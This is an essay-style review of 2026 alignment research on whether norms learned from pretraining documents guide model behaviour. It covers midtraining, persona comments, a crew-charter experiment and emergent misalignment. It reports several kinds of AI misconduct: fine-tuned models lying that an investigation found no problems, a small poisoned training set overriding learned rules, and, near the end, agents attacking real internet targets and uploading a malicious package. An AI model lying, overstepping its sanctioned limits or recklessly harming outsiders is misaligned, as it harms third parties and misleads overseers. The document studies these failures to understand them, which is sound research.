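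In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) made two sets of 5,400 synthetic documents in which institutions found that considering animal welfare led to better results. One set never mentioned AI, while the other added that compassion for animals comes naturally to AI assistants that have learned to be helpful and honest. A small Llama model trained on the second set showed noticeably more concern for animals than one trained on the first. This shows that the connection to AI matters, but the experiment doesn't compare stated norms with descriptions, because neither set told readers that they ought to care about animals.

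In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared training a model on about 3,000 documents of this kind with training it on examples of an assistant giving compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77 percent and the one trained on answers scored 40 percent. The comparison was uneven because the first model was trained on about 27 times as many tokens. After further training on 2,500 examples of ordinary, unrelated instruction following, the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 examples they were practically equal.

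*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to training on stated norms. The researchers had a language model read about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining corpus and insert a comment into each, judging what it had read by a written constitution. The comments were in the first person, averaged 53 tokens, and followed a marker that identified the speaker as the assistant. The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of this text, and then on conversations in which the assistant talked in the same way.

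They tested the models on dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. In one, an AI discovers that someone faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and has to choose between reporting this and keeping the drug available. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than models trained without them. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the same comments only at the end of pretraining didn't help on these dilemmas, although adding documents late had worked well for Tice and colleagues.

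The comments affected the assistant even on points that post-training didn't cover. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it would have with those examples, whereas a model trained without the comments never cited it.

The voice of the comments mattered a great deal. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers put the comments in the third person, and the model then followed the constitution hardly better than one that had seen no comments. A model that has read a norm as somebody else's may be like Hart's atheist, who can report the rule about hats in church without following it. This is only one comparison, at a scale where the method had little effect on the dilemmas. But in the larger models too, the gains on the dilemmas depended on post-training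 in which the assistant kept the voice of the comments.

In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that their models misbehaved more often in a staged test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the models to behave well as a particular character, and that good conduct only partly carried over when they played a different one.

Stated reasons do seem to help when the assistant is the one giving them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the assistant only gave advice.

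A model can learn from the advice column what flatmates and spouses owe each other without treating those norms as advice to an AI with access to an inbox. These experiments suggest that the norms are more likely to guide the model if some other text, or post-training, connects them to the character the model plays. They also suggest that whoever writes that text has a good deal of power over what the model does.

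### What 164 examples can undo

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well norms learned from documents survive later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter gives rules for choosing the crew for each job, such as preferring qualified crews that have had fewer jobs that year, and never mentions price. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew.

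The researchers then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't favour either motive. When they tested the copies on cases where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. So far, these results match the guidance claim, because the documents alone determined which motive each copy acted on.

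The researchers repeated the practice stage but replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that contradicted the documents. The first copy now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. In conversation, however, the first copy's answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and as much support for it, as before.

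This result is less absurd than it sounds, because only the 164 examples showed which motive mattered, and all of them favored the same one. In the other 98 percent, both motives led to the same behavior. A new clerk who had studied the charter might also conclude from such evidence that the office didn't really follow it. Still, the result suggests that good documents may not protect a model from careless training later, and real post-training data surely contains more than a few examples that reward the wrong thing.

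Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents alone could get a model to follow a rule. They trained it on documents covering all seven of the charter's clauses, but on examples involving only five. The model followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without the documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions of AIs obeying them. Most norms in a corpus appear as some mixture of worked examples and general descriptions, and the worked examples seem to account for much of the effect.

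Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also became more likely to give harmful advice and to praise AI domination of humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

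That last result is hard to explain if the models had learned no norms. Insecure code and harmful medical advice have almost nothing in common except that decent people avoid giving either to someone who trusts them. A model that had learned no norms would have no basis for connecting the two. Under the persona selection model, the training examples implied that the assistant was a character who harms people, and the model filled in the rest of that character from the corpus, so the corpus still guided its conduct, but towards harm.

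Documents about aligned AI don't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that theirs gave no protection against it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and Bruce W. (2026) report that people often can't tell from reading a training set whether it will cause broad misalignment, although an AI forecaster can predict this much better than chance.

The pretraining text may still affect how far misaligned behavior spreads after narrow training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting, where the researchers controlled how much of the pretraining data followed a "misaligned" pattern and then trained models narrowly on that pattern. For an easy task, the share in pretraining hardly mattered. For a harder task, a larger share raised a measure of how widely the pattern spread, relative to its effect on the task itself, from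 about 0.20 to 0.37. Perhaps a model can take on a complicated bad character only if its pretraining data already included one.

### Absent, outweighed or misapplied

A model may break a norm for at least three reasons. It may never have learned the norm. It may have learned the norm but given more weight to something else. Or it may misapply the norm, because it has the facts wrong or extends the norm to a case the norm doesn't cover.

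The charter experiment rules out the first explanation, since the model could still state the rules and endorse them. There is some evidence that the rules were outweighed. After the 164 examples, the model followed the charter less often the more the charter's crew cost compared with the cheapest one, whereas price had made little difference before. Someone who cares about a rule but will pay only a limited amount to follow it would behave the same way. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that chose only on price would also pick the charter's crew by mistake more often when the prices were close.

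In another experiment with reinforcement learning, models that wrote out their reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, studied how models justify breaking norms. They took norms about fairness and cheating from Social-Chem-101, had another model write self-interested opposites, and fine-tuned three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on the result. In one scenario, executives have intervened to favour somebody, and the model can either reveal this or claim that an investigation found no problems. The original Llama model revealed the intervention for the sake of transparency, while the fine-tuned version lied and explained that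 this would "maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage".

Confidentiality is a real norm, and people do misapply it in this way. The fine-tuned models also described withholding information as setting clear boundaries. But this is weak evidence that models distort norms without being trained to, because the fine-tuning data was full of self-protective reasoning and the models' vocabulary closely followed it. The sample is also small. Nguyen and colleagues report that 85 percent of the fine-tuned Llama model's justifications were self-interested, which was 17 of the 20 they read for that condition. Most of the Qwen model's justifications remained moral.

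When Nguyen and colleagues instructed the fine-tuned Llama model to be honest and fair, all of its justifications appealed to moral principles. When they gave the original model the opposite instruction, 85 percent of its justifications became self-interested. Both models evidently contained the norms, and a few sentences in the prompt determined whether they were used. A user could therefore prompt a model either to follow the norms or to disregard them.

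These dilemmas were fictional, but a more serious case involved real people and organisations. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It reports that in 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took unsanctioned action against real targets on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, and nobody had told them to stay off the internet. The institute wasn't yet sure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

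The agent may therefore have misapplied the norm against attacking strangers rather than rejected it, like someone who fires a real gun believing it is a stage pistol.

Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found two recurring problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning leads a model to misapply a norm, while recklessness lets the task outweigh it. The two probably reinforce each other, much as a person who badly wants to finish a job is quick to believe that nobody will get hurt.

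In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Plausibly, the model in such incidents gave the task more weight than the norm, partly through wishful thinking. If so, more text condemning such attacks may not be enough. Training would also have to include tasks where following the norm gets in the way of success, and reward the model for giving up on them.
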